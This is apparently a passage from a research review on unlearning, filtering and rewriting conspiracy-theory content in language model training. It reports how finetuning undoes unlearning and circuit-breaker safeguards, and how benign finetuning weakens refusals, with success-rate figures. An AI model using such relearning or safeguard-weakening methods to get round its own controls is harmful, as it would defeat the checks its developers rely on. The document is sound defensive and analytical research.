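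Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much text it takes to undo RMU, using medicine as the unwanted subject. Their largest model had 1 billion weights and was pretrained on about 20 billion tokens, from which they had filtered most medical pages. After RMU, it needed only 0.15 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model, barely more than filtering alone required. Applying gradient ascent at intervals throughout pretraining raised the figure to 2.09 million. Circuit breaking is also easy to undo. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that several hundred steps of finetuning or fewer can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind.

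A newer method, *BLADE* (2026), scored 0.970 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness on the TOFU benchmark, where NPO scored 0.640. Its performance also fell after a single pass of retraining, but that pass used the forget set itself, so it may have taught the model the facts again.

These attacks require access to the weights, so they matter most for models that anyone can download and for developers who keep training their own models. Users of a closed chatbot can only reword their questions.

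### A forget set for the staged Moon landing

Nobody has reported unlearning the Moon-hoax theory. An attempt would use a forget set of articles and posts that assert the theory, and a retain set of histories of the Apollo programme, neutral descriptions of what believers claim, and rebuttals. The invented sentences below are compared with this one from the forget set: "NASA filmed the Moon landing in a studio, and the waving flag proves it."

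| Kind of retain text | Example | Words of the forget sentence it contains | Longest shared run |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | NASA broadcast the Moon landing live, and the astronauts planted a flag. | 8 of 14 | 3 words |
| Description | Hoax believers say that NASA filmed the Moon landing in a studio. | 9 of 14 | 8 words |
| Rebuttal | The waving flag does not prove that NASA filmed the Moon landing in a studio. A rod held it out. | 12 of 14 | 8 words |

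The developer most wants to keep the rebuttal, which has the most in common with the text to be forgotten. Whole articles would overlap less than these sentences do, but probably still more than the texts in the standard benchmarks. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) found that WMDP's biology forget and retain texts share an average of 20.8% of single words and 5.5% of two-word phrases.

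What follows is inference from the formulas, not experimental evidence. Take gradient ascent first. Suppose the model gives "studio" a score of $s$ after "NASA filmed the Moon landing in a", and a score of $s + d$ when "Hoax believers say that" comes before those words. Let $p_f = \sigma(s)$ and $p_r = \sigma(s + d)$ be the two probabilities. Forgetting lowers $s$ at a rate of $1 - p_f$. Retaining the description raises both $s$ and $d$ at a rate of $\alpha(1 - p_r)$. The score in the description therefore changes at a rate of

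$$-(1 - p_f) + 2\alpha(1 - p_r).$$

Once the model has stopped asserting the claim, $p_f$ is near 0, and the probability that it completes the description correctly settles at $p_r = 1 - 1/(2\alpha)$. This is 50% with equal weights and 90% with $\alpha = 5$. Under NPO the first term fades, so $p_r$ can recover almost fully. A real model has far more than two parameters, but the calculation suggests that NPO should do less harm to descriptions and that neither method has to destroy them. Both methods can succeed if the model uses the words "Hoax believers say that" to distinguish describing the claim from asserting it.

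RMU has a different difficulty. A hidden state depends only on the current token and the ones before it, so if a hoax article and a history both begin "The Moon landing", their states at that point are identical. The forget loss pulls this state towards $cu$ and the retain loss pulls it towards $h_0$. If the opening is equally common in both sets, the total is lowest at

$$h = \frac{c\,u + \alpha h_0}{1 + \alpha},$$

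a mixture of noise and the original. A user who begins a question with "The Moon landing" would get this mixture whatever the rest of the question says. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes a related criticism, that such methods disturb activations without regard to which features they carry.

Hu and colleagues took questions from MMLU and replaced one wrong answer in each with a term common in the forget set. In an algebra question, for example, one of the options became "Mpro", the name of a viral enzyme. The correct answer was unchanged, but the RMU model's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. The accuracy of the models trained with gradient ascent or NPO hardly changed. An RMU model trained to forget hoax articles might similarly lose accuracy on any question that mentions Apollo.

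In another test, Hu and colleagues paired a question about material the models had been made to forget with an unrelated question. For Harry Potter and a benchmark of famous people, the models reproduced only a third to a half as much of the original answer to the unrelated question as they did when it was asked alone. Hu and colleagues did not report how much the same pairing worsens the original model's answers, so unlearning may not account for the whole drop. The result is still worrying for rebuttals, which always combine the unwanted claim with the facts against it.

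Circuit breaking would face the same conflict over shared openings, but the developer could avoid part of it by using a chatbot's answers instead of articles. Answers that affirm the hoax would go into the forget set, and answers that refute it into the retain set. The model would then probably break down when it starts to affirm the theory, but it might also break down partway through a rebuttal, just after stating the claim it was about to reject. This depends on whether the model's activations differ enough between asserting a claim and mentioning it, which a developer could check with a linear probe before starting.

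The developer also has to find the hoax texts. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that methods for undoing the effect of mislabelled or poisoned data get rapidly worse when the developer has identified less than 80% of it. For a popular theory, 80% would be hard to reach because the developer would have to find forum threads and paraphrases too.

The risk that the retain set will reteach what a model was supposed to forget is less serious for conspiracy theories than for hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* used general Wikipedia text as its retain set because text closer to the subject tended to have this effect. A retain set of descriptions and rebuttals would teach a model what hoax believers say, but the developer wants the model to know that, so a recovery test that shows it still knows the claim doesn't count as a failure. A more suitable test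 would adapt Deeb and Roger's method to measure the model's propensity to affirm the theories. The developer would make the model stop affirming several theories, retrain it to affirm some of them, and see whether it began to affirm the others too. The test would need a control model that had never affirmed them, since the retraining might simply teach credulity.

### Experiments on false stories

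Makovska and Fletcher (2026), in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, tested unlearning on two narratives: that NATO's expansion forced Russia into war against Ukraine, and that the United States exploits Taiwan and will abandon it. Both are contested political explanations rather than claims of a secret plot, but like conspiracy framings, they assign blame and can be expressed in many different sentences.

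They used four models with about 12 billion weights and prompts in up to four languages. The forget set contained the models' own answers endorsing a narrative, and the researchers supplied no corrections to put in their place. They compared gradient ascent, two versions of it with retain losses, and NPO, saving each model every ten steps. Early versions had changed little, and later ones often wrote broken text, so the researchers selected versions in between with the score

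$$\text{SCE} = s(1 - g)^2,$$

where $s$ is the share of endorsements that disappeared and $g$ the share of answers that became unusable. The table gives results for the selected versions.

| Type of prompt | NATO: endorsements removed | NATO: unusable answers | Taiwan: endorsements removed | Taiwan: unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain why the narrative is true | 74% | 13.6% | 77% | 3.5% |
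| Explain what some commentators claim | 66% | 12.4% | 68% | 1.5% |
| Compare it with another explanation | 70% | 8.1% | 58% | 2.0% |

The forget set came only from prompts of the first type, so the effect carried over to other ways of raising the subject. The methods failed completely in some cases, which the averages don't show. When Qwen answered in Traditional Chinese about Taiwan, all four methods increased its endorsements, from 64 out of 150 to between 88 and 103. An automatic classifier produced the counts, and about a quarter of the answers it flagged as endorsements were not clear endorsements according to the manual labels.

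Some of the published answers have faults that the score doesn't measure. When researchers asked one unlearned model to summarize the view that the war is a consequence of NATO expansion, it replied that the war was the result of Russian aggression, not NATO expansion, instead of summarizing the view. Another model, asked why NATO expansion had forced Russia into the conflict, wrote that Ukraine wasn't joining NATO and had no plans to. The claim about plans was false, because Ukraine had written the aim of joining into its constitution in 2019. Makovska and Fletcher think such replies show that the models already contained opposing explanations, hidden behind the dominant one. But the replies may show only that suppressing one answer makes its opposite more likely.

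After unlearning, the model TAIDE-Gemma got a perfect score on the Taiwan narrative in English. All 61 of its endorsements disappeared, no answer was unusable, and its accuracy on a sample of MMLU fell by only 1.3 points. But when asked to summarize the argument that the United States uses Taiwan for its own interests, it wrote about semiconductors and arms sales instead. Its perplexity on the answers it was meant to retain rose from about 2 to 220. Neither the score nor the MMLU result showed this loss, which would be serious for a model that has to explain conspiracy theories to people who have encountered them.

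Removing one detail of a false story can leave the rest in place. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, studied how models learn such stories from misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some models trained on the posts failed to reproduce the inflated number of arrests but still said that people had been arrested for arson. A developer who checked only for the number would think those models had not learned the story.

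Training a model on corrections after unlearning can also bring back some of what it had unlearned. *OFFSIDE* (2025) tested five unlearning methods on rumours about football transfers, using models that read both images and text. One method cut a model's score for reproducing the material it was meant to forget from 9.86 to 0.57. When the researchers then trained the model on the true facts about the same players, the score rose to 4.55. They conclude that the method had hidden the rumours without erasing them. But the material to be forgotten also included true details, such as a player's height, which the corrections taught again, so the rise overstates how much of the rumours came back. A different method almost stopped the model from writing the rumours, but the model still picked them out of a list nearly as often as before (62.9% against 64.4%).

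Other studies have targeted false beliefs more generally. *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (2025) aims to improve a model's reasoning. It identifies the beliefs behind the model's wrong answers, applies gradient ascent to the false ones and strengthens the true ones. The survey *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes earlier work on factual errors and on associations between professions and gender, and lists stereotypes in training data as a topic yet to be explored.

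*CURaTE* (2026) comes nearest to testing unlearning on well-known myths, because it uses the questions in *TruthfulQA*. It counts an answer as a success if it resembles a refusal such as "I don't know". A model could therefore succeed on a question about who carried out the 9/11 attacks by declining to answer it.

None of these studies tests both whether a model has stopped affirming a false claim and whether it can still refute the claim. Makovska and Fletcher came closest, since their prompts asked for summaries and comparisons as well as endorsements. But their classifier checked only whether an answer endorsed the narrative, so someone would still have to grade the summaries for accuracy and the rejections for sound evidence.

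## Filtering and rewriting the pretraining data

Further training often brings unlearned material back, so a developer may prefer to remove unwanted text from the corpus before training. The best evidence for this approach comes from biology and medicine, where a program can recognize much of that text by its vocabulary. Conspiracy theories are harder to filter, so some developers might do better to keep the subject in the corpus and change how it is presented.

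### The Deep Ignorance experiments

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, to see whether filtering could keep them from learning biology relevant to weapons. Their filter has two stages:

1. **Keyword blocklist.** Llama 3.3 70B picked out technical terms from 15,231 research papers on sensitive topics. The researchers kept a term only if those papers supplied at least 40% of its occurrences in a larger set of biology papers. This left 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses". The blocklist flags any document that contains two or more of them.
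2. **Classifier.** A small model, finetuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, decides which of the flagged documents to remove.

Looking up words takes little computing power, so the whole process used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A weaker filter also used the classifier, but only on the selective mix of text used at the end of training.

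The researchers tested the models with questions from the WMDP benchmark, many of which can be answered without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer without showing it the options.

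| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Sensitive biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their general ability hardly changed.

O'Brien and colleagues then finetuned the filtered models on the sensitive papers to try to teach them the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with post-training safeguards did. Finetuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not teach them the material either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking.

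Part of this protection would not carry over to conspiracy theories, because conspiracy articles are free. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good text, since WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on their papers and questions.

Filtering also did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The filtered models answered questions about a paper well when the researchers supplied its abstract. This is a weakness if the aim is to keep people from learning about pathogens. For conspiracy theories it is partly an advantage, because a filtered model could still explain a theory if the user or a search engine supplied a good fact-check. But it could also repeat a hoax article from the same search.

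### Filtering tokens and training against the removed text

A document filter has to keep or remove a whole news report, even if only one sentence of it repeats a hoax. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing individual tokens instead. They treated medicine as the unwanted subject and biology as a related subject to keep, in models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Their classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program.

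They tested two ways of filtering the tokens it selects. Removal replaces each one with a placeholder. Loss masking leaves it readable but does not train the model to predict it, so the loss becomes

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other.

After token filtering removed medical tokens from its training data, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, it did as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering also reduced the model's ability in biology less than document filtering did.

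Loss masking might suit conspiracy theories better than removal, though nobody has reported trying it. Suppose a fact-check reads "The flag waves, so NASA filmed the landing in a studio. In fact a rod held the flag out." If the classifier flags the first sentence, loss masking lets the model read the claim but trains it to produce only the rebuttal. Removal would leave the rebuttal without the claim it answers. Rathi and Radford point out that a model may still learn something about masked tokens by reading them. That is a drawback when the aim is to keep a model ignorant of medicine, but it could help a model that has to answer conspiracy claims.

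The method would work less well for framings. In "the inquiry found nothing, which tells you who paid for it", the suspicion comes from the sentence as a whole, so a classifier would have to select all of it, and do the same for accusations on any subject.

DETER, the method that Glarou and Jaggi tested on medicine, also uses the text that a filter removes. They removed the most medical 20% of the corpus. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step of gradient ascent on a sample from the most medical quarter of the removed text. The ascent steps make medical text less probable under the model, while the ordinary steps preserve its performance on other text.

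The benefit grew with model size. In the smallest model (113 million weights), undoing DETER took three times as many tokens of medical papers as undoing filtering alone, and in the largest (about 1 billion weights), it took 20 times as many. But the absolute amounts were small, since undoing filtering alone took only 0.10 million tokens.

The figure for filtering seems to conflict with the 300 million tokens of finetuning that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. The experiments differ in many ways, including model size, but the main reason may be that they measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical papers, which can improve as the model picks up their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested models on specific facts. If this explanation is right, a filtered model could learn to write like a conspiracy site after very little finetuning,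 even if it took much longer to learn the details of any theory.

DETER also makes a classifier's mistakes more harmful. When a classifier wrongly flags a document, ordinary filtering only removes it from the training data, but DETER may train the model not to produce it. For example, wrongly flagging a fact-check about the Moon landings could make the model less likely to produce the rebuttal.

### Why conspiracy theories are harder to filter

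Levy and colleagues argue that conspiracy theories share no vocabulary that separates them from other text. Lists of typical terms exist for some topics, but keeping one for every topic would be impractical. They also point out that people often can't recognize a conspiracy theory without knowing something about the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues' 40% rule would let poor terms onto a conspiracy blocklist. Words beginning with "conspir-" would narrowly qualify because 41% of the LOCO documents that contain one come from conspiracy sites, even though most conspiracy documents in LOCO contain no such word.

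A developer filtering biology data can also ignore whether the writer approves of an experiment. An article that condemns a dangerous experiment may describe it in as much detail as one that recommends it, so a filter can reasonably remove both. But the developer wants to keep articles that condemn the Moon-hoax theory, and these use the same words as the theory's supporters.

### How detectors fail

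A classifier that uses more than keywords may still learn to detect the tone of conspiracy writing instead of the claim. Liu, Thompson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ConspEmoLLM-v2* with tweets promoting COVID-19 conspiracy theories. They had GPT-4o rewrite each tweet once in a neutral tone and once in a positive tone, and discarded rewrites that no longer conveyed the theory. The table shows how many tweets each detector identified.

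| Detector | Original tweets | Neutral rewrites | Positive rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConspEmoLLM, built to use emotional cues | 61.9% | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| ChatGPT | 94.7% | 62.5% | 32.8% |
| ConspEmoLLM-v2, trained on rewrites too | 88.1% | 97.6% | 96.0% |

Some of the rewrites counted as failures may actually be neutral. In a published example, the original tweet calls the director of the World Health Organization guilty of killing his own people, while the rewrite says that there are allegations against him. GPT-4o and a human judge both decided that the rewrite still conveyed the theory, although it only reports the accusation.

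Liu and colleagues rewrote only conspiracy tweets, so the new detector's recovery in the last row could come from recognizing GPT-4o's style rather than conspiracy content. That would explain why it did better on the rewrites than on the originals. Testing it on harmless tweets rewritten by GPT-4o would show whether it relies on style.

In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test of seven misinformation detectors on 16 datasets, including one of COVID-19 conspiracy tweets. They used a language model to change surface features of true and false texts, such as tone and word choice, and then reversed the pattern between training and testing. For example, the false texts might be formal in training and informal in the test. The average accuracy of one detector, DeBERTa, fell from 80.2% to 6.7% when they reversed tone and to 6.4% when they reversed word choice. Random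 guessing would be right about half the time, so the detector must have learned the tone or wording instead of the content.

A real corpus would rarely reverse the pattern this completely, so these figures are a worst case. Wan and colleagues used differences already present in the conspiracy tweets, and the results were uneven. DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 45.7% when the link between the label and the predictability of the wording was reversed, and from 82.0% to 66.0% when the link with sentiment was reversed. Its accuracy hardly changed for topic and rose for style. Two language models that the researchers prompted instead of training were much less affected by the rewriting, but they classified only 54% and 59% of the original texts correctly. Newer models would probably do better, though running one over trillions of tokens is expensive.

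A filter with these faults would tend to keep a calm article claiming that NASA staged the Moon landings and remove an angry one that rebuts that claim.

### Why most of the removed documents would be mistakes

Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when its targets are rare. Suppose that 0.1% of a corpus promotes conspiracy theories, and that a filter catches 90% of those documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million documents, there are 1,000 targets and the filter removes 900 of them. It also removes 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990. The share of removed documents that are targets is

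$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{900}{900 + 9{,}990} \approx 8\%,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of targets in the corpus, $r$ is the share of targets caught and $f$ is the share of other documents wrongly flagged. For half of the removed documents to be targets, $f$ would have to fall to about 0.09%.

On one labelled test set, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98% of the sensitive biology, but only 44% of what it flagged was sensitive biology. The share of correct removals was probably much lower in web text, where sensitive biology is rarer than in the test set, which contained more than a third. The researchers did not measure that share. Even after the classifier checked the flagged documents, the list of removals included a news item about oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia page about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, and a question about protecting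 software from copying.

A conspiracy filter would make mistakes of its own:

- **Fact-checks and encyclopedia articles**, which repeat the claims they reject.
- **News reports** about believers, court cases and politicians who promote a theory.
- **Investigative journalism** about real plots, which also describes secret meetings and hidden documents.
- **Crime reporting and angry political commentary**, which can resemble conspiracy writing in tone.

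Documents that describe or rebut conspiracy theories matter most for refutation. If they outnumber the filter's targets by three to one, roughly the ratio in Mendu and colleagues' audit, a corpus of a million documents with 1,000 targets contains 3,000 of them. If the filter wrongly flags half of these because they share so many words with the targets, the corpus loses 1,500 documents. That is only 0.15% of the total, so it would hardly affect scores on the general tests that O'Brien and colleagues used, but the model would lose half of the material it needs to answer a believer.

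The filter would still have reduced the share of documents on these subjects that promote a theory, from 25% (1,000 of 4,000) to 6% (100 of 1,600). The 100 that remain would probably be the calmer and more plainly written ones.

### Adding, rewriting and tagging

A developer can get a similar improvement without losing so much text on the subject. The table continues the invented example. Its second row adds 6,000 accurate documents, and its last row assumes that a model correctly rewrites every document the filter flags, so that 900 articles promoting a theory become explanations of why it is wrong.

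| Approach | Documents promoting a theory | Documents describing or rebutting one | Share promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 3,000 | 25% |
| Adding accurate text | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Filtering | 100 | 1,500 | 6% |
| Filtering and rewriting | 100 | 3,900 | 2.5% |

Levy and colleagues propose adding accurate text on every conspiracy topic until it far outweighs the theories, but they did not test the idea. This approach avoids deciding which documents to remove, but it requires listing the topics and finding or writing the texts. Wei and colleagues' finding that a larger corpus dilutes a memorized passage gives the idea some support. Its weakness is that a model learns to match its output to the kind of document in the prompt. Thousands of extra fact-checks would make a rebuttal more likely after a neutral question, but they might barely change how the model continues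 a paragraph from a hoax site.

The best test of rewriting and tagging concerns harmful requests, not conspiracy theories. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different versions of the data. They used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3, adding context and explanation. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. They turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, then turned those dialogues into educational articles on ethics.

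After post-training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then finetuned them on school mathematics problems, which is enough to weaken many safeguards, and tested them again.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages that scored 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
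| The same, plus articles on ethics | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest text made the model slightly worse than not filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as a readiness to comply with harmful requests. Because each of the last two rows adds to the one before it, the table doesn't show what the refusal dialogues or the articles would achieve alone. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from this project, the filtered ones were not consistently harder to finetune into harmful behaviour than the unfiltered one.

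For conspiracy theories, the rewritten pages are the most relevant part. A good rewrite of an article about the Pentagon's windows would state the argument and explain the blast-resistant glass. The rewriting model has to know about the glass, and a small model might invent an explanation instead. The rewrites should also be consistent with one another. O'Brien and colleagues had a model rewrite biology papers to contain false information, but training on the rewritten papers did not make their filtered models more resistant. They suspect that rewriting each paper separately failed to teach any coherent belief.

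Maini and colleagues also tested tagging, in which they inserted a special marker at random points in harmful text so that the model learned to predict the marker near such material. When the model writes, a program compares several possible continuations at each step. It discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker and chooses the most probable continuation from the rest. Tagging reduced the success rate of harmful requests to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the researchers introduced the tags only during finetuning.

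A developer could tag pages that promote conspiracy theories in the same way, or tag every page with a rating of its source. The model would probably still learn the theories, just as a model learned most of the false facts in Slocum and colleagues' documents despite the warning notices. Maini and colleagues' marker, however, is used to steer the model away from certain text as it writes. This could interfere with rebuttals, because a rebuttal usually restates the claim, and if the marker becomes likely at that point, the program may discard a sentence that the rebuttal needs.

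### Who decides, and what if the theory is true

Each of these methods needs someone to define what counts as a conspiracy theory. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who filters a corpus must decide which data is "good". O'Brien and colleagues avoided the question by using an existing benchmark as their target. Maini and colleagues gave a language model written instructions for scoring pages, so the scores depended both on the choices of whoever wrote the instructions and on how the model applied them.

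A company could do the same for conspiracy theories, or rely on fact-checkers or a list of unreliable sites. Filtering out false claims requires someone to establish what is true on thousands of subjects, some of them disputed. Filtering out framings will also remove correct accusations made in a suspicious style. A list of sites is simpler, but it would remove accurate articles from fringe sites and keep false ones from newspapers. Outsiders can seldom judge these choices. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers said they filtered harmful text from their pretraining data, but none specified exactly what or how much they removed.

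Suppose a developer had prepared a corpus early in 2015, months before American regulators accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. A post alleging that carmakers rigged their cars to pass would have looked like a conspiracy claim. Filtering out the post and rewriting it would each have left a different problem once the news came out.

A model trained on filtered data would lack the early allegations, but it could use news reports supplied in its prompt. The developer could also restore the missing documents through further training. Rathi and Radford expect this to be reasonably efficient, because filtering has most of its effect early in training. DETER would make it harder, because it is designed to slow the relearning of removed material. A model trained on tagged data would already know the allegation, and the developer could stop steering it away from the subject. A developer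 who had added text it believed was accurate might have included the company's denials.

Rewriting could do the most damage because the model would have been trained on many explanations of why the allegation was false, some of them fabricated during rewriting. To correct this, the developer would need to have kept the original pages and a record of why it changed each one.

A developer could avoid much of the problem by filtering or rewriting only claims that investigators have already examined and rejected. But then every new conspiracy theory would stay in the corpus until someone investigated it.

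## Whether removal weakens recognition and refutation

Developers filter out or unlearn conspiracy material so that a model affirms fewer conspiracy theories, but the model may also get worse at recognizing conspiracy claims and framings, refuting them with accurate facts, and understanding why people believe them. These abilities draw on different knowledge, so a model could lose one and keep the others. No study appears to have removed conspiracy material from a corpus and then tested these abilities. The closest evidence on recognition comes from work on toxicity (insults, slurs, threats and obscenity), and the closest on refutation comes from experiments in which commercial chatbots argue with people about conspiracy theories.

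### Filtering out toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found that filtering toxic documents out of a corpus made models less likely to write toxic text but also slightly worse at identifying it. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on versions of C4 and the Pile. An automatic classifier, Perspective API, scored each document's toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers removed every document above a chosen threshold. They then finetuned each model to identify toxic or hateful text and tested it on new examples. The table shows how the results for the Pile changed relative to a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

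| Documents removed | Data remaining | Identifying toxicity | Generating toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 97.4% | −0.9% | −9.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 90.8% | −1.0% | −18.1% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 80.7% | −1.6% | −26.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 60.1% | −2.7% | −31.1% |
| Any word from a list of obscenities | 70.7% | −1.6% | −28.0% |

The strictest filter seems worthwhile, since it cut toxic output by almost a third and reduced the model's ability to identify it by less than 3%. But finetuning on labelled examples may have restored some of the ability that the filter removed. A chatbot gets no such finetuning before it has to notice a conspiracy theory in an ordinary conversation.

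The strictest filter also removed 40% of the corpus, so part of the loss may come from having less text of any kind. On C4, the same threshold lowered scores on question-answering tasks, most of them unrelated to toxicity, by an average of 2.7%. The best evidence against this explanation comes from a reversed filter, which Longpre and colleagues used to remove the least toxic 8% of C4. The resulting model was 1.4% better at identifying toxicity, though it also generated 15.6% more of it. Filters that removed low-quality pages improved identification too, even when they discarded about half of the corpus. Recognition therefore seems to depend more on which text a developer removes than on how much.

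### Adding text from 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, started with a clean corpus and added toxic text to it. They suspected that a model which has seldom seen toxicity represents it poorly. A model has to represent more features than its hidden state has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature:

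$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

Entanglement is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 if it is the same as or opposite to another direction. Steering a hidden state by $\alpha$ along $v_i$ also moves it by $\alpha(v_i \cdot v_j)$ along $v_j$. At an entanglement of 0.8, pushing 10 units against toxicity also moves some unrelated feature by 8.

The researchers first trained a tiny transformer to represent twelve artificial features in only four dimensions. When one group of features was rare in the training data, its directions were more entangled than those of the other features. As the researchers added examples of the rare features, their entanglement fell towards the others' average of about 0.8.

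They then trained 1-billion-weight Olmo models from scratch on six mixtures. Each mixture had the same amount of C4, and text from the forum 4chan made up between 0% and 25% of the total. Models trained on more 4chan text were steadily better at judging whether a passage was toxic when the prompt included four worked examples. The researchers also fitted a linear probe to each attention head. The probes were only about one percentage point more accurate on average in the 25% model than in the model trained without 4chan text, but more heads reached high accuracy, and steering uses those heads. When the researchers held the number of training tokens equal, scores on the general exam MMLU stayed between 31.2% and 32.8%, so the added text did no obvious damage.

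Without any intervention, the base models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan in their training data rose from 0% to 20%. But most methods for reducing toxicity worked much better on the models trained with 4chan data. The table gives toxicity on prompts from the ToxiGen dataset, on a scale of 0 to 100, and loss on ordinary web text, where higher means worse prediction.

| Treatment | Toxicity, clean corpus | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean corpus | Loss, 10% 4chan |
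|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Finetuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it predicted ordinary text better. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one, so its toxicity score of 2.6 is less impressive than it looks. The benefit also depends on the method, since finetuning on good answers showed almost none. Steered toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data and rose again above that, though it stayed below the clean model's. Li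 and colleagues warn that other developers would have to experiment to find the best share for their own models.

### From toxicity to conspiracy theories

The 4chan posts came from the site's "politically incorrect" board, where QAnon began, so they must have contained many conspiracy theories as well as slurs. But Li and colleagues tested the models only for toxicity and general ability.

Their results probably apply best to recognizing a conspiracy framing, because a framing, like an insult, is visible in the text itself. A model can learn from examples that "the FBI cleared him, so the FBI is in on it" turns counter-evidence into proof, without knowing anything about the case. Removing most of those examples would probably weaken recognition somewhat. The loss might be smaller than for toxicity, because newspapers and fact-checkers print conspiracy claims in full but usually leave out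 slurs. A filter that removed only texts promoting the theories would leave plenty of quoted examples.

The toxicity experiments have no equivalent of factual rebuttal, since recognizing an insult doesn't require outside knowledge, such as facts about blast-resistant glass. Question-answering scores fell in Longpre and colleagues' experiments, but this is at most a hint that a filter aimed at one kind of text can also remove useful facts about other subjects.

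The steering result is the least certain to carry over. Steering away from toxicity removes nothing essential from a polite answer, but a rebuttal has to state the claim it rejects. A developer would therefore need to know how much the direction for affirming a claim overlaps with the direction for mentioning it, which the entanglement formula could measure. More examples might separate the two directions, as they did for the rare features in the tiny transformer. But those features were distinct sequences, while a hoax article and its fact-check share most of their vocabulary.

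The amounts of text also differ greatly. The clean model had seen very little toxic text, and the best mixture was 10% toxic text. Conspiracy material probably makes up less than 1% of an ordinary corpus, with or without filtering. Neither study shows what would happen if a developer reduced it from, say, 0.5% to 0.05%.

### Precise knowledge and broad propensities

In the biology experiments, by contrast, filtering kept out hazardous knowledge without harming other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues reconcile this with the toxicity results by distinguishing precise knowledge from propensities. They suggest that the knowledge filtering can keep out comes from a small subset of the training documents. A model can show a propensity, such as writing toxic text, without precise knowledge, and it may need to have learned what the bad behaviour looks like to avoid it.

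They present this as speculation. It rests on a comparison of studies that differ in what the developers tried to remove, but also in model size, filters and tests. A better test would use equally strong filters to remove a body of facts and a style of behaviour from the same corpus.

Conspiracy theories are hard to place in this division. A claim is precise, but a famous one appears in very many documents. A framing is a pattern of argument, so it belongs with the propensities. The last column of the table below applies the hypothesis to four invented cases.

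| Material | Precise? | Appears in few documents? | Likely result of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure claim: a council hid poison in one town's water tower | Yes | Yes | The model never learns the claim |
| Famous claim: NASA staged the Moon landings | Yes | No | The model still learns it from news, encyclopedias and jokes |
| Detail for a rebuttal: why some Pentagon windows survived | Yes | Often | The model loses it if the filter removes fact-checks |
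| Framing: every denial proves the plot | No | No | The model still learns it from thrillers, political commentary and reports of real plots |

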